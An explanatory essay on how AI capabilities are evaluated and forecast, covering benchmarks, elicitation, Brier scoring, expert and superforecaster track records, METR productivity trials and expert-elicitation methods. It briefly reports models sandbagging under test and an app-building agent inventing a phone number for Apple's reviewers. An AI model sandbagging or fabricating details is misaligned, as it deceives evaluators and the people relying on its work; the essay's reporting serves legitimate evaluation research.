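# Designing institutions that evaluate AI capabilities reliably

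## What a capability judgement is and who makes one

Evaluating AI capabilities means finding out what AI systems can do, for example whether a model can write working software, coach a novice through a laboratory procedure or break into a computer network. Developers, the companies that build and train the models, use the results to decide on safeguards and release dates. Governments, insurers, investors and customers also use them, but mostly cannot check them. The field is small. Andrew Freedman, whose non-profit Fathom campaigns for independent checks on AI companies, estimated in NPR's autumn 2026 news report *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* that it has a few dozen organisations worldwide. But demand is growing. That autumn, executives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, SpaceXAI and NVIDIA signed a voluntary pledge to work with an independent auditor or evaluator.

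A capability judgement is a claim about what an AI system can do, now or in the future, based on tests, expert opinion or both. Examples are "this model can find security flaws in widely used software" and "models will run a small business unaided by 2029". These claims need very different evidence, and the people best able to support one may have little to contribute to the other.

### Four terms and an example

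A small firm might want to know whether an AI model could do its monthly expenses, which means reading a folder of photographed receipts, converting any foreign amounts and calculating the right total.

The capability here is totalling the receipts under stated conditions, including the tools and time available. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025), a scientific review prepared for governments, defines capabilities as the range of tasks a system can perform and how competently it performs them. What a model can do differs from what it usually does and what it is allowed to do. A model able to total the receipts may usually skip the faded ones, and its developer may have trained it to refuse documents that show card numbers. *A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* (2025) describes part of this distinction with two older terms, "competence" for having a capability and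 "performance" for displaying it successfully, which is all a tester can observe.

A benchmark is a standard set of tasks with a fixed method of marking. Here it might be 200 folders of receipts whose correct totals someone has already worked out.

The harness is the software around the model during the test. It gives the model the photographs, a calculator and a currency table, and stops the run after ten minutes. Without the calculator, the same model may fail folders it would otherwise pass. An "agent" is a model that acts through tools over many steps. Testing one therefore means testing the harness and model together, according to *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, an engineering guide from Anthropic, which develops the Claude models.

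Elicitation is the effort spent on getting a model's best performance. The firm might reword its instructions, let the model check its sums twice, or train it further on last year's receipts. The AI Security Institute's *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*, from the British government's testing body, covers these methods under the names prompt engineering, scaffolding and fine-tuning, and adds the adjustment of model settings and the breaking of safeguards that hide an ability. (The word has a second use, for the procedure that draws estimates out of human experts.)

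### A score, a ceiling and a prediction

Suppose the model gets 120 of the 200 folders right. One person reports that it scored 60%, another that it could reach 85% with a better harness, and a third that small firms will soon stop paying bookkeepers. All three may cite the same test, but it directly supports only the first claim.

To check a score, a reader must know the exact version of the model, the tasks, the harness, the number of attempts and the marking rule. The number of attempts can make a large difference. A model that succeeds at a task three times in four will, over three tries, succeed at least once about 98% of the time but succeed every time only about 42% of the time. The first figure matters to a firm that can pick the best of three answers, and the second to a firm that uses every answer unchecked. Marking can also be wrong. Anthropic describes a flight-booking test that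 Claude Opus 4.5 "failed" because it found a loophole in the booking policy that served the customer better than the expected answer.

Jo and Wilson (2025), in *Position*, argue that a score is an inference about capability and never a direct measurement of it. Most AI benchmarks borrow, usually without saying so, the simplest model from human testing:

φ = θ + ε

Here φ is the observed score, θ the true ability and ε random error that averages out to zero. On that assumption more questions and more attempts bring the tester steadily closer to the truth. Jo and Wilson think the assumption fails for AI, because so many of a model's errors follow a pattern. For a single question *i* they propose something closer to

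φᵢ = θᵢ + s(xᵢ) + r(h) + g(c) + … + εᵢ

where *s* is the shift caused by the wording of the question, *r* the shift caused by the model's settings and *g* the shift caused by context, such as standing instructions in the harness. Repetition under one fixed set-up shrinks ε and leaves the other terms untouched. If the firm's instructions are confusing, a thousand runs will yield a very precise figure for how the model copes with confusing instructions.

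The claim about 85% therefore needs its own evidence. One clean success shows that the model can do a task, provided the answer was not in its training data, but a failure shows only that this attempt, with this harness and budget, did not work. *Restricting the Model, Missing the System* (2026) describes a developer's own capability result as a lower bound because someone with a better harness or more computing power may get further.

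How much more a model can do than a given test shows varies from model to model. In *Claw-Eval* (2026), a benchmark for AI agents, researchers ran two models on 161 tasks at low, medium and high reasoning budgets, which limit how much intermediate work a model may do before it answers. A task counted only if the model passed it in all three attempts. Gemini 3.1 Pro gained 23.6 percentage points between the low and high budgets, nearly all of it between medium and high. GPT-5.4's scores stayed within 3.7 points of each other across the three budgets. The low-budget scores gave no indication of which model would gain more. *Frontier Lag* (2026), an audit of academic papers on AI capabilities, cites 2024 work by the non-profit evaluator METR in which differences in elicitation (the methods used to draw out a model's abilities) changed results on certain agent tasks much more than a change of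 model version did.

When a model fails a task after reaching its limit on how much text it can process, the test may have understated its ability. *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (2026) describes a joint testing exercise in which one model reached this limit in about 81% of the tasks it failed on Cybench, a set of hacking challenges. But most successes in the exercise came early, and gains slowed sharply long before the limit, so a higher limit might have turned few of the failures into successes.

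Anyone who says a model cannot do a task should report how hard they tried to get the model to do it. After about a year of testing, the AI Security Institute said it still had a long way to go before it could claim to be near the ceiling that a well-motivated user might reach. It also warned that testers will overestimate a model if they tune a harness on the same tasks they later use for the score, which they can avoid by keeping the two sets of tasks separate. Models may also sandbag, meaning that they do worse under test than elsewhere. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that researchers have observed this in experiments.

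Whether firms dismiss bookkeepers depends on prices, habits, liability and what happens when a total is wrong, and the 200 folders contain no information about these. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) similarly separates what a model can do, which a capability test shows, from the risk it poses. Benchmarks can also miss harms. In one study covered by the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, models that researchers had trained to sound warm became 10 to 30 percentage points more likely to make errors such as giving unsafe medical advice, while their benchmark scores stayed close to those of more reliable models.

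Claims about what an AI system can do in the world need evidence gathered there, such as human uplift studies and trials in real settings. An uplift study compares people who have the AI system with people who have only existing tools such as internet search. Kapoor, Kirgis and colleagues (2026) describe a real-world trial in *Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities*, in which they asked an agent to build a simple iPhone app and publish it in Apple's App Store. The agent succeeded with one avoidable human intervention, after it lost track of some login credentials. It also made up a phone number for Apple's reviewers. The experiment cost about $1,000, with $25 spent on programming and almost all the rest on checking whether Apple had finished its review. The result is a valuable early warning to people who run app stores, and no benchmark of coding puzzles would have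 provided it. But it comes from a single run, and Kapoor and colleagues accept that a one-off success may be weak evidence about a typical attempt and that such trials cannot rank models cleanly.

Successor systems that do not exist yet cannot be tested, so a claim about them is a forecast. The evidence for it consists of past trends, a stated probability, a date, a condition that will settle whether it was right, and the forecaster's record on earlier questions.

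### Who makes the claims

Six groups of people make most of the public claims about AI capabilities.

- Developers' staff know how the model was built and how to get good work out of it. They lack distance from the result.
- Government institutes can draw on classified information and stand apart from the companies. Thurnherr, Trager and colleagues, in *Who Should Develop Which AI Evaluations?*, list the cost of the work as the main drawback.
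- Non-profit and commercial evaluators know how to test, often in one specialised field such as biology. They lack bargaining power, because the developer decides what they may see and for how long.
- Academics know the theory of measurement and have a strong incentive to publish. They often lack money, computing power and early access, so their papers may describe older models or weaker set-ups than the best available.
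- Forecasters know how to turn mixed evidence into a probability and how to keep score. Most have never seen an unreleased model.
- Prominent commentators, among them well-known scientists, executives and writers, have an audience and sometimes long experience of the field. Many have neither run the tests they discuss nor kept a record of their predictions.

The groups overlap, and people move between them. Robin Bloomfield, a founder of the safety consultancy Adelard, told NPR that evaluators need expertise, so their careers have probably crossed with those of the people they assess. The ability to run rigorous outside evaluations is also concentrated in a handful of well-resourced organisations, according to Ziosi and colleagues.

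### Skill, forecasting discipline and standing

People may take someone's judgement of AI seriously for three separate reasons. The first is technical skill, the ability to get a model to perform and to notice when a test has gone wrong. The second is forecasting discipline, the habit of putting probabilities and dates on predictions and then checking them. The aim is calibration, which means that events given a 70% chance, for example, happen about 70% of the time. The third is standing, the reputation, title or public prominence that makes others listen.

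Testing AI systems and forecasting their capabilities are skills learned through different kinds of practice. An engineer who runs tests gets feedback within hours and can become very good at it. But her predictions about 2029 can't be checked until then, and only if someone has written them down, so she may go her whole career without learning that her predictions run too high or too low. A forecaster with an excellent record on elections and inflation lacks practice in running tests. Anthropic's engineers advise that when a strong model scores zero over many attempts, the task is usually broken. Someone who reads only the published results cannot easily see that, and may base a careful forecast on a faulty score.

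Standing is the loosest of the three because it depends on the audience. Kapoor and colleagues note that industry leaders, safety organisations and policy analysts widely cite METR's graph of the length of tasks that models can complete. But skill in testing does not persuade every audience. Curi (2026), in *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops*, reported that some outside evaluators had come under attack for close ties to effective altruism, a philanthropic movement with a long-standing concern about AI risk. Such ties may be a fair reason to ask about bias, but neither they nor a famous name can settle whether a measurement is right.

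### What developers know and others do not

Differences in skill matter more because not everyone can see the same evidence. Developers know what data went into a model, what problems came up during training and how the model did on internal tests. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* finds that much of this stays undisclosed. The leading companies also have internal systems more capable than anything the public can use, so an outsider who tests the best public model may be testing an outdated one. Outsiders cannot rebuild a model to check it either, because training a frontier model costs hundreds of millions of dollars.

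Regulators may not know to ask about systems that a company uses only in-house. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (2026) explains that whether a law applies to a system depends on facts such as its training compute, capabilities and uses, but the regulator has no power to demand those facts until it has shown that the law applies.

There are good reasons for some of the secrecy. According to Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), certain details would help malicious actors, and others, such as information about computing power and training, are commercially sensitive. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) accept this in *Frontier AI Auditing* and conclude that publication alone will never be enough, because interpreting the confidential material also requires expertise. They point out that public documents rarely give the precise conditions of a test or reveal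 whether the company softened or withheld a bad result.

The developer of a model knows the most about it and also has the most at stake. Thurnherr and colleagues describe a conflict of interest in producing favourable evaluations, and what counts as favourable depends on the capability. High scores in programming attract customers and investors, while a high score in weapons-related biology may oblige the same company to add costly safeguards or delay a release. A developer therefore has reason to search harder for the limits of a model's ability in programming than in weapons-related biology. Because elicitation can change a result so much, published results can be skewed even if nobody falsifies anything.

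Outsiders have some knowledge that developers lack. Government testers bring national security expertise, specialists think of probes that a company's own team would not, and users keep finding abilities that no test had revealed. But outsiders mostly lack a way to combine this knowledge with the internal evidence. Anthropic has said that it wants to close the gap between what evaluators understand about a company's systems and what the company itself understands. In October 2026 it voluntarily began giving a METR team access like that of employees, which no law then in force required.

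### What a dedicated body could supply

A body set up to judge AI capabilities could supply six things that the present arrangement provides only in part:

- scored forecasts, in which named people give dated probabilities and someone later compares them with events;
- comparable tests, with the harness and budget published beside every score;
- access to unreleased models, logs and staff on terms that evaluators need not negotiate afresh each time;
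- funding that does not depend on the goodwill of the developer under test;
- checks on the evaluators themselves, for instance by asking them to measure something whose correct value the checker already knows;
- published findings that make clear whether the evidence supports a score, a ceiling or a prediction, and how strongly.

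## Whose forecasts and claims about AI have proved accurate

Forecasters have made scoreable predictions about AI for only a few years, and many of the scored questions are about a small number of benchmarks. So far, most groups have underestimated recent progress on benchmarks, though not in every case. People are also poor judges of how much AI speeds up their own work.

### Scoring a record

A scorer can judge a forecaster's calibration only over many predictions. The scorer takes all the events the forecaster gave a 70% chance, counts how many happened, and does the same for each other probability she used.

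A forecaster can be well calibrated and still of little use. Someone who knows that about 40% of a tournament's questions usually end in "yes" can answer 40% every time. Her numbers will match events, but they give no hint of which events to expect. The Brier score covers both qualities. For a yes-or-no question it is

(p − o)²

where *p* is the stated probability and *o* is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. The scorer averages this over all the questions. Zero is perfect, 1 is the worst possible average, and a person who says 50% every time gets 0.25.

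Suppose that Ana and Ben make five forecasts about the firm that wants a model to total its receipts.

| Event within a year | Happened? | Ana's forecast | Ana's score | Ben's forecast | Ben's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A model gets 180 of the 200 folders right | Yes | 70% | 0.09 | 95% | 0.0025 |
| A free model does equally well | Yes | 70% | 0.09 | 95% | 0.0025 |
| The cost per folder halves | Yes | 70% | 0.09 | 95% | 0.0025 |
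| A model gets all 200 right | No | 60% | 0.36 | 95% | 0.9025 |
| The tax office accepts unchecked totals | No | 20% | 0.04 | 5% | 0.0025 |
| **Average** | | | **0.134** | | **0.183** |

Ana and Ben both leaned the right way on four of the five questions, and Ben was closer on all four. Ana still has the better score, because Ben's one confident mistake accounts for almost all of his total. Five questions are far too few to show that she is the better forecaster. If a model had got all 200 folders right, Ben would have averaged 0.0025 and Ana 0.094.

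Squaring the errors gives forecasters a reason to be honest, because they get the best expected score by reporting what they believe. Someone who believes an event has a 70% chance can expect a score of 0.21 if she says 70%, and a worse score of 0.30 if she says 100%.

Brier scores are only comparable between people who answered the same questions. Someone who gives a 1% chance to each of a long list of unlikely disasters will have an excellent average score in most years, but that score is almost no evidence of her skill.

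### Claims that nobody can score

Many of the best-known statements about AI lack a probability, a date or an agreed test. *2025 in AI predictions*, a collection of public claims with a verdict on each, includes Elon Musk's prediction that AI would "probably be smarter than any single human next year". The verdict is "mostly false", with the caveat that AI's uneven abilities make the prediction hard to judge. A model may beat every human at recalling case law but lose to a child at some visual puzzle. Musk did not specify which comparison would count, or whether "probably" meant 55% or 95%.

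In the same collection, Aidan McLau gave a 60% chance that during 2025 one of OpenAI's o-series models would solve a Millennium Prize problem, one of a short list of famous open problems in mathematics. None did, so his Brier score on that question is 0.36.

Vague claims are more likely to come true because more outcomes fit them. Eli Lifland, a co-author of the scenario *AI 2027*, argues in AXRP's interview *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026) that detailed hypotheses are valuable even when each one is unlikely, but that someone who avoids taking a stance will be right more often. An audience that remembers only whether a commentator was right will therefore reward vagueness.

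Some forecasting panels handle a loosely defined term by choosing in advance who will decide whether it applies. One such term is artificial general intelligence (AGI), which roughly means AI that can do most mental work at least as well as people. In a 2026 survey, the Forecasting Research Institute, a non-profit that studies prediction, gave a definition of AGI that covers both performance and cost, and asked whether more than half of its panel would agree before 2100 that AGI exists. This makes the question possible to score, but the answer also depends on the opinions of future panel members.

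### Standing and accuracy

In the 1980s, the psychologist Philip Tetlock saw respected analysts disagree so deeply about the cold war that he wondered what "expert" meant (Harford, 2026, *AI can forecast the future. Should we let it?*). He collected more than 80,000 probability estimates from 284 people who commented or advised on politics and economics for a living. In *Expert Political Judgment* (2005), he reported that their forecasts were less accurate on average than simple rules such as extending the current trend. The experts most in demand with the media were also more overconfident than their less famous colleagues.

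Tetlock and Barbara Mellers later ran large forecasting tournaments and called the most accurate participants superforecasters. According to the Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*, Mellers and colleagues found in 2015 that superforecasters could tell which events would happen as reliably 300 days ahead as ordinary forecasters could 60 days ahead. So some people are much better at forecasting than others. But those tournaments mostly covered world affairs over months, and a good record in them does not guarantee accurate forecasts about AI over a decade.

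Burgman, McBride and colleagues (2011), in *Expert Status and Performance*, tested whether experts' standing is linked to their accuracy. They ran six workshops in Australia and New Zealand with 123 experts in fields such as public health, frog biology and weed ecology. After brief introductions, the participants privately rated themselves and one another from 0 to 10 on how well they would do on test questions. They then estimated five to ten quantities that the organisers could check, for example from unpublished experimental results. Most then discussed their answers and estimated again.

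The experts' ratings of their own expertise agreed closely with their colleagues' ratings of them, with correlations from 0.68 to 0.94 across the workshops (1 is a perfect match and 0 is no relationship). This was true even where most of the participants were strangers who had heard only a one-minute introduction. High ratings mostly went to people with long experience, and in some workshops to those with more publications or higher qualifications.

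Those ratings were a poor guide to who got the answers right. Burgman and colleagues correlated the ratings with the size of the experts' errors, so a negative correlation means that higher-rated experts tended to be more accurate. The correlations ran from −0.39 to 0.22 before discussion and from −0.47 to 0.12 after it, and none was statistically significant.

This is weaker evidence against standing than it may appear. Each workshop had between 13 and 25 participants, and in a group of 20 a correlation must reach about 0.44 to be statistically significant. Five of the six correlations after discussion were negative, as would be expected if respected experts were modestly more accurate. The participants were also estimating existing facts, not forecasting. Still, the study shows that a group can agree confidently about who its best judges are and be largely wrong. Burgman and colleagues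 conclude that the only way to find the accurate people is to test them.

*Eliciting improved quantitative judgements using the IDEA protocol*, a later study of 76 people who answered questions about the Great Barrier Reef, found much the same. Participants' titles, ages and types of employer made no clear difference to their accuracy or calibration. But the 54 who had published at least one paper or technical report were somewhat better calibrated than the 22 who had not. Some research experience may therefore help, even if being a professor adds nothing further.

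### Forecasts of AI progress

The best-documented comparison of experts and superforecasters on AI began in 2022, when the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 169 people for a tournament on threats to humanity. When the Institute published *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, 38 of the 172 questions had been resolved. Four of these concerned AI benchmarks, and on all four the models did better than either group had thought likely. On average, domain experts had given the actual results a 24.6% chance and superforecasters 9.7%. Both groups were furthest off on gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad, which AI systems achieved in July 2025. Experts had given this an 8.6% chance and superforecasters 2.3%. If these are treated as yes-or-no forecasts, the Brier scores are about 0.84 and 0.95, both very poor on a scale where 0 is perfect and 1 is the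 worst possible.

Across all the resolved questions, however, the two groups were almost equally accurate. The experts' higher expectations helped them on AI and hurt them on climate technology. They had expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $3.50 a kilogram in 2024, the superforecasters had expected $4.50, and the true figure was $7.50. One possible explanation is that specialists lean towards fast progress in their own fields, which looks like insight when the field moves fast. The experts and superforecasters easily beat members of the public, but individually they failed to beat a rule that extended the existing trend. (The median of many forecasts did considerably better than a typical individual.)

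The Institute now runs a regular panel of AI experts, superforecasters and members of the public. In late 2025 it asked them to forecast the best model's score on LiveCodeBench Pro Hard, a set of difficult programming problems. The median expert expected 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached 33% soon after the survey closed.

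GPT-5.2 got that score on the benchmark's problem set for the third quarter of 2025. The problems change over time, and later sets may be harder, although the Institute will count at least 33% as the final answer. The sets are also small. A reader's comment below the article puts the number of problems at 15, which would mean that GPT-5.2 solved five and that the forecast, though much too low, missed by about three problems. The reader adds that the four leading models had earlier solved only one problem each, but three different problems between them.

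In the spring of 2026 the panel forecast METR's 80% time horizon, which is the length of task a model can complete 80% of the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. The best model had a horizon of 1.5 hours when the survey opened on April 20. The median forecast for the longest horizon by the end of 2026 was 3.4 hours among experts, 3.5 among superforecasters and 3 among members of the public. On May 8, three days before the survey closed, METR reported a horizon of 3 hours 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model, according to the Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026).

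The public's median was therefore too low within days, because the record cannot fall. The other two medians were 18 and 24 minutes away from it, with more than seven months left. These differences are too small to rank the groups, given how hard METR finds it to measure long horizons. The groups differed far more about when a model would manage eight-hour tasks at the same success rate. The median forecast was 2028 among superforecasters, 2030 among experts and 2037 among the public. Superforecasters had been more sceptical than experts in 2022, but now expected this milestone sooner.

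Enthusiasts recruited online also forecast benchmark results reasonably well. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI trends, published *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress*, which covers 421 people who answered a survey by AI Digest. Most were fairly junior, and half expected machines to outdo humans at every task by 2030.

| Question for the end of 2025 | Median forecast | Outcome |
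|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench, machine learning research problems (1 = human experts' level) | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| FrontierMath, very hard mathematics | 40% | 40.7% |
| SWE-bench Verified, fixes to real software | 88% | 80.9% |
| OSWorld, simple computer tasks | 60% | 72.6% |
| Cybench, hacking challenges | 62% | 82% |
| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
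| Americans who name computers or technology as the country's main problem | 2% | about 0.6% |

The forecasters were nearly right on the first two benchmarks, too high on the third and too low on the next two. They were least accurate about how AI would affect the world, where they had less data to extrapolate from. Those who expected human-level machines by 2030 were about as accurate over one year as those who expected them later. In the 2022 tournament, short-term accuracy also had almost no correlation with beliefs about the risk of human extinction.

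### A forecast that ran ahead of events

*AI 2027*, published in the spring of 2025, is unusually easy to score because it describes, with dates and numbers, how AI might come to automate AI research and reach superintelligence by the end of 2027. In early 2026, the AI Futures Project graded its own scenario in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* and estimated that progress on the measurable items had run at roughly 65% of the predicted pace.

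AI 2027 predicted a score of 85% on SWE-bench Verified by the middle of 2025, but the best model reached 74.5%. OpenAI's valuation reached $500 billion about four months later than predicted, while its revenue was slightly higher than predicted, at about $20 billion a year instead of $18 billion.

The 65% figure depends on how the authors combined their results. They averaged by category because seven of the 15 predictions concerned computing power. A direct average of all 15 would have been 75%, and the median 84%. The coding time horizon grew at 1.04 times the pace of a central trajectory from the authors' model, but at only 0.66 times the pace of the curve on the graph they originally shared, which contained an error. A neutral scorer might have made different choices, and one reader complained that words such as "frequently" left the authors room to grade their qualitative predictions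 generously. Still, they published their calculations and a result that was unflattering to them.

They next erred in the other direction, lengthening their estimates during 2025 of when the big changes would come. In the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), they wrote that coding agents had improved faster than they had expected over the previous three to five months. Daniel Kokotajlo shortened his estimate of the doubling time of METR's time horizon from 5.5 months to 4, and Lifland shortened his to 4.5.

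A much bigger test was due at the end of 2026. At the scenario's pace, the 80% horizon would by then reach about 120 hours, or three working weeks, while the panel's median expert had forecast 3.4 hours. The AI Futures Project no longer expected progress to be as fast as in its scenario, but a gap that large can help show which view of AI is more accurate, which a difference of a few points on a benchmark cannot do.

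AI systems now make forecasts too. In *Evaluating LLMs on Real-World Forecasting Against Expert Forecasters*, Lu (2025) compared Brier scores on 464 questions and found that the best models apparently beat the general crowd but did much worse than a group of experts. That has since changed. In July 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute found that AI agents were statistically indistinguishable from skilled human forecasters on its own test, according to *Tetlock Among the Machines* by de Neufville (2026), who works with a company that builds such agents. In September, for the first time, an AI won the Metaculus Cup, a seasonal forecasting contest on a wide variety of events, and other AIs came second and fifth. None of these results show how well AIs predict AI capabilities in particular.

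### The METR productivity trial

Benchmark forecasts can be checked against a clear number. Judging how much AI helps people at work is harder, even for the workers themselves.

Between February and June 2025, METR asked 16 experienced open-source developers to list tasks from their own projects. For each of 246 tasks, it randomly decided whether the developer could use AI. Beforehand, the developers expected AI to cut the time they needed by 24%. Economists consulted by METR predicted a 39% cut, and machine learning researchers predicted 38%.

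The tasks took 19% longer with AI, with a margin of error from 2% to 39%. Afterwards the programmers still believed that AI had cut the time they needed by about 20%. They were wrong even about the direction of the effect, although they knew their own projects well, had just done the work and had no product to sell.

The finding applies to the tools of early 2025. In August 2025, METR began a new trial with ten of the original programmers and 47 new ones. METR (2026) reported that this time the returning programmers took 18% less time with AI and the new ones took 4% less. Both margins of error include zero, ranging from 38% less time to 9% more for the returning programmers and from 15% less to 9% more for the new ones.

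METR does not trust these figures either. Many programmers no longer wanted to do half their work without AI, and some refused to take part. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50. Between 30% and 50% of participants admitted to holding back some tasks that they did not want to do without AI. One participant completed none of the tasks that had to be done without it. The people and tasks that AI helps most were therefore likely to be missing, so METR thinks the true speed-up was probably larger than its estimate, but it calls the data "only very weak evidence" for how much larger. In its shorter *February 2026 progress report* (2026), METR goes further and writes that the data suggest recent models cause "material acceleration", though it adds that the method has become unreliable.

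### Developers' claims about their own speed

Developers make similar claims about themselves, and outsiders have few ways to check them. Anthropic surveyed its technical staff, and the median respondent said AI had doubled their coding speed. The AI Futures Project cites this survey alongside METR's trial and points out that even a real doubling would speed up AI research overall by much less, because researchers also need computing power for experiments.

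The survey recorded the staff's impressions, the kind of evidence that misled METR's programmers. Those programmers thought they were working about 1.25 times as fast with AI, but they were working at about 0.84 times their normal speed. If Anthropic's staff overestimated by the same proportion, their reported doubling would shrink to a gain of about a third. We can't know whether they did. They had newer tools and probably more practice with them, and they worked on different problems.

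The spread of answers is another reason for caution. A reader of the AI Futures Project's grading noted that reported speed-ups in the document accompanying Claude Opus 4.6 ranged from 30% to 700%. Some of that variation may be real, since AI helps with some jobs far more than others. But a company could announce almost any figure in that range and find an employee whose estimate supported it.

Self-reports by a developer's staff are thus weak evidence for a claim about acceleration, and a model's ratings of its own maker's work would be weaker still unless outsiders could check a sample of them against the work. A randomized trial inside the company would be better, but it would run into the same problem METR did, because few engineers at an AI company will want to give up their own product for half the week.

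The AI Futures Project has already had to correct for this kind of optimism. It estimated the speed-up of early 2025 before METR published its first trial, and later accepted that the figure was too high. As a result, its revised estimate for the end of 2025 was close to what it had originally assumed for the start of the scenario.

### Inside knowledge and a stake in the answer

Company leaders have been more accurate about AI progress in general. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared several groups' forecasts with actual progress over the 18 months to October 2026. He found that superforecasters and the public had underestimated progress most and AI experts somewhat less, while the leaders of AI companies had been slightly too optimistic. Developments the leaders expected within six months typically happened within six to 18 months.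 Todd also checked his own forecasts from March 2025 and found that progress had been faster than he predicted.

The leaders had the advantage of inside information. An executive who has seen an unreleased model at work is partly reporting what she saw when she predicts what the public will have in six months. She also knows what the company intends to do. Many participants in the AI Digest survey made forecasts that were too low, partly because they expected developers to avoid publishing high Cybench scores, which would attract scrutiny. An insider would have been less likely to make that mistake.

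But the leaders could have the same record if they always promised rapid progress and happened to do so while progress was rapid. Their stake in the answer pushes them to make such promises, and only a period of slow progress would distinguish between the two explanations. Todd also relied largely on public statements and had to decide which to count. Such grading can leave many predictions unresolved. *Situational Awareness a two year scorecard* (2026) assessed eight major predictions from a 2024 essay that forecast AGI by 2027, and found three on track, one wrong and four still undecided.

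Developers' inside knowledge seems to have outweighed their stake in the outcome when they forecast progress over the next six to 18 months on measures that outsiders can check, so a forecaster would be unwise to ignore what they expect. Developers have as large a stake in claims about how productive their own staff have become, but the checks on those claims are much weaker. METR's trial suggests that closeness to the work may not help at all in judging productivity.

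There isn't enough evidence yet to rank experts, superforecasters and company leaders more firmly. The groups have mostly answered different questions at different times. The AI results from the 2022 tournament rest on four benchmarks, which are hardly independent because one advance in training can raise the scores on all of them. The order of the groups has also shifted, as the forecasts for eight-hour tasks show. The Forecasting Research Institute asks everyone on its panel, including industry leaders, the same questions, so it could eventually publish comparable scores for each group. The next large batch of questions from the 2022 tournament resolves in 2030. One is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that AGI exists, which the superforecasters gave a 1% chance and the experts 9%.

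## Combining the judgements of several experts

In the 2022 tournament on threats to humanity, the median forecast was considerably more accurate than a typical participant's. Combining forecasts works because some experts guess too high and others too low, so their errors partly cancel. It works less well if the experts hear each other's answers before giving their own or understand the question differently. Organisers try to prevent both problems with structured expert elicitation, a fixed procedure for questioning experts and combining their answers.

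### From a question to a combined estimate

A panel advising the small firm with the receipts needs a precise question, such as "By 31 December 2027, will a model on public sale total all 200 folders correctly in a single run, with a calculator, a currency table and ten minutes per folder?" If the firm asked whether AI will soon be able to do its expenses, each expert would have to guess what "soon" and "do" meant.

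The panel then goes through five steps.

1. The organiser sends out the question with some background material, and the experts ask about anything unclear. Nobody gives an estimate yet.
2. Each expert privately writes down the lowest probability she finds plausible, then the highest, then her best estimate. Thinking about both extremes first makes her less likely to fix on one number too early.
3. The organiser shows everyone the estimates without names, and the experts exchange reasons. One may know that faded receipts defeat most models, and another that a developer has just solved this problem.
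4. Each expert privately gives a second estimate, whether or not she has changed her mind.
5. The organiser combines the second estimates by a rule chosen in advance.

Recording each expert's estimate before they hear from the others lets the organiser see later who changed their estimate and in which direction. Choosing the rule for combining the estimates in advance prevents the organiser from trying several rules and keeping the one that gives the answer they like best.

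### Delphi and IDEA

The best-known procedure of this kind is the Delphi method. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) has used a version of it to assess AI. According to the OECD's *Methodology for assessing AI capabilities using the Survey of Adult Skills (PIAAC)*, experts in a classical Delphi rate anonymously and independently in at least two rounds. After each round they learn the group's average rating, and the rounds continue until the experts agree.

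The IDEA protocol (investigate, discuss, estimate, aggregate) combines parts of several older procedures. Methods Blog's *Who to Trust?* (2018) describes how a diverse group of experts first investigates the questions and privately gives best estimates with ranges. The experts then compare their answers and discuss them with a facilitator's help, but they don't have to agree. After the discussion, they privately make second estimates, which the organiser combines mathematically.

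Both procedures limit the influence of status. In an open meeting, people would probably follow the colleagues they rate highly. In workshops that Burgman and colleagues ran in Australia and New Zealand, the experts whom their peers rated highly were not reliably the most accurate. Under Delphi, an expert doesn't learn who gave which answer, so a famous professor's estimate has no more influence than anyone else's. IDEA protects less against this during the discussion, when everyone can hear who is speaking. But the second estimate is private, so a junior researcher can still disagree with the professor without anyone in the room finding out.

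The disadvantage of Delphi's stronger anonymity is that experts see a group average without the reasons behind it, so an expert who sees that the others are more optimistic can't tell whether they know something she doesn't. If the rounds continue until everyone agrees, some people may also move towards the average just to finish. Reasons are especially valuable in judging AI, because the relevant facts are new and scattered. The OECD gave its experts a shared mailing list and a meeting because perhaps only one or two of them would know about a particular system that could do a task. IDEA therefore seems the better choice for most questions about AI capabilities, if the facilitator can stop one person from dominating the discussion.

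### Averages and odds

Suppose that three experts finish with estimates of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.9 that a model will pass the firm's test. The simplest way to combine them is a weighted average:

P = w₁p₁ + w₂p₂ + … + wₙpₙ

Here each *p* is an expert's probability, each *w* is that expert's weight, and the weights add up to 1. With equal weights the result is 0.53. With weights of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 it is

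0.6 × 0.2 + 0.3 × 0.5 + 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.36

If the most optimistic expert has a weight of 0.6 and the most pessimistic 0.1, the combined estimate is 0.71. The choice of weights can therefore affect the estimate as much as the experts' judgements do.

Another method is to average the odds. The odds of an event are *o* = p/(1 − p), so a probability of 0.9 means odds of 9 to 1. The geometric mean of the odds is

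O = (o₁ × o₂ × … × oₙ)^(1/n)

and the combined probability is P = O/(1 + O). The three experts' odds are 0.25, 1 and 9. Their product is 2.25, its cube root is about 1.31, and the combined probability is 1.31/2.31, or about 0.57.

That is close to the equal-weight average of 0.53, but the two methods diverge when someone is nearly certain. If two experts say 0.5 and a third says 0.99, the average is 0.66 and the geometric mean of odds gives 0.82. If the third expert moves to 0.999, the average hardly changes, but the geometric mean of odds gives 0.91. This sensitivity to extreme estimates is an advantage if she has excellent evidence, but a serious flaw if she is merely overconfident. An estimate of exactly 0 would make the result 0 whatever the others thought, so organisers who use this method need to limit how extreme an answer can be.

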